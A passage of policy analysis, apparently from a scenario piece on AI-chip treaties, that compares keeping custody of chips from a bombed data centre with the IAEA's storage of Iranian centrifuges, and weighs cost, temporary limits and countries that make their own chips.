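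Losing track of chips could be as serious as losing track of uranium. A state could move surviving chips out of a bombed data centre and run them elsewhere. In the 17 months between the first strikes and the November board meeting, 10,000 H100s could have done about 90% of the computation for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

### Did custody work?

Supporters of the agreement can argue that sealed storage kept Iran's equipment out of use at low cost. The equipment stayed in storage for more than three and a half years, and Iran began taking machines out only after the United States had broken its commitments. In 2020, the IAEA put the cost of all its extra monitoring in Iran at €9.2 million a year. Renting out 10,000 H100s at November 2026 prices could bring in that much in about two weeks. Iran might also have refused to sign an agreement that required it to destroy the machines, because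 it would have had less to bargain with if the other side stopped complying.

Critics reply that the agreement left Iran's nuclear capacity in place. It let Iran keep its engineers, workshops and some research on advanced centrifuges. Before the deal was final, JINSA, an American group critical of the talks, argued that the IAEA would need to hold Fordow's dismantled equipment off-site under its own lock and key. The final terms required Iran to move that equipment, but only to another Iranian plant. Many of the limits were also temporary. Even if the United States had stayed in the agreement, the cap on working centrifuges would have expired after 10 years and the monitoring of stored ones after 15.

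Destroying the stored centrifuges would probably have made little difference in the long run, although the critics are right that the capacity survived. The roughly 1,300 advanced machines in storage helped Iran expand quickly at first, but by August 2024 they made up at most about an eighth of the advanced centrifuges it had installed, and Iran had built the rest.

Custody could therefore work better against a state that has to import its chips, provided that other countries stop selling them. China makes its own chips, so a treaty body could no longer track new ones once China expelled the inspectors from its factories.
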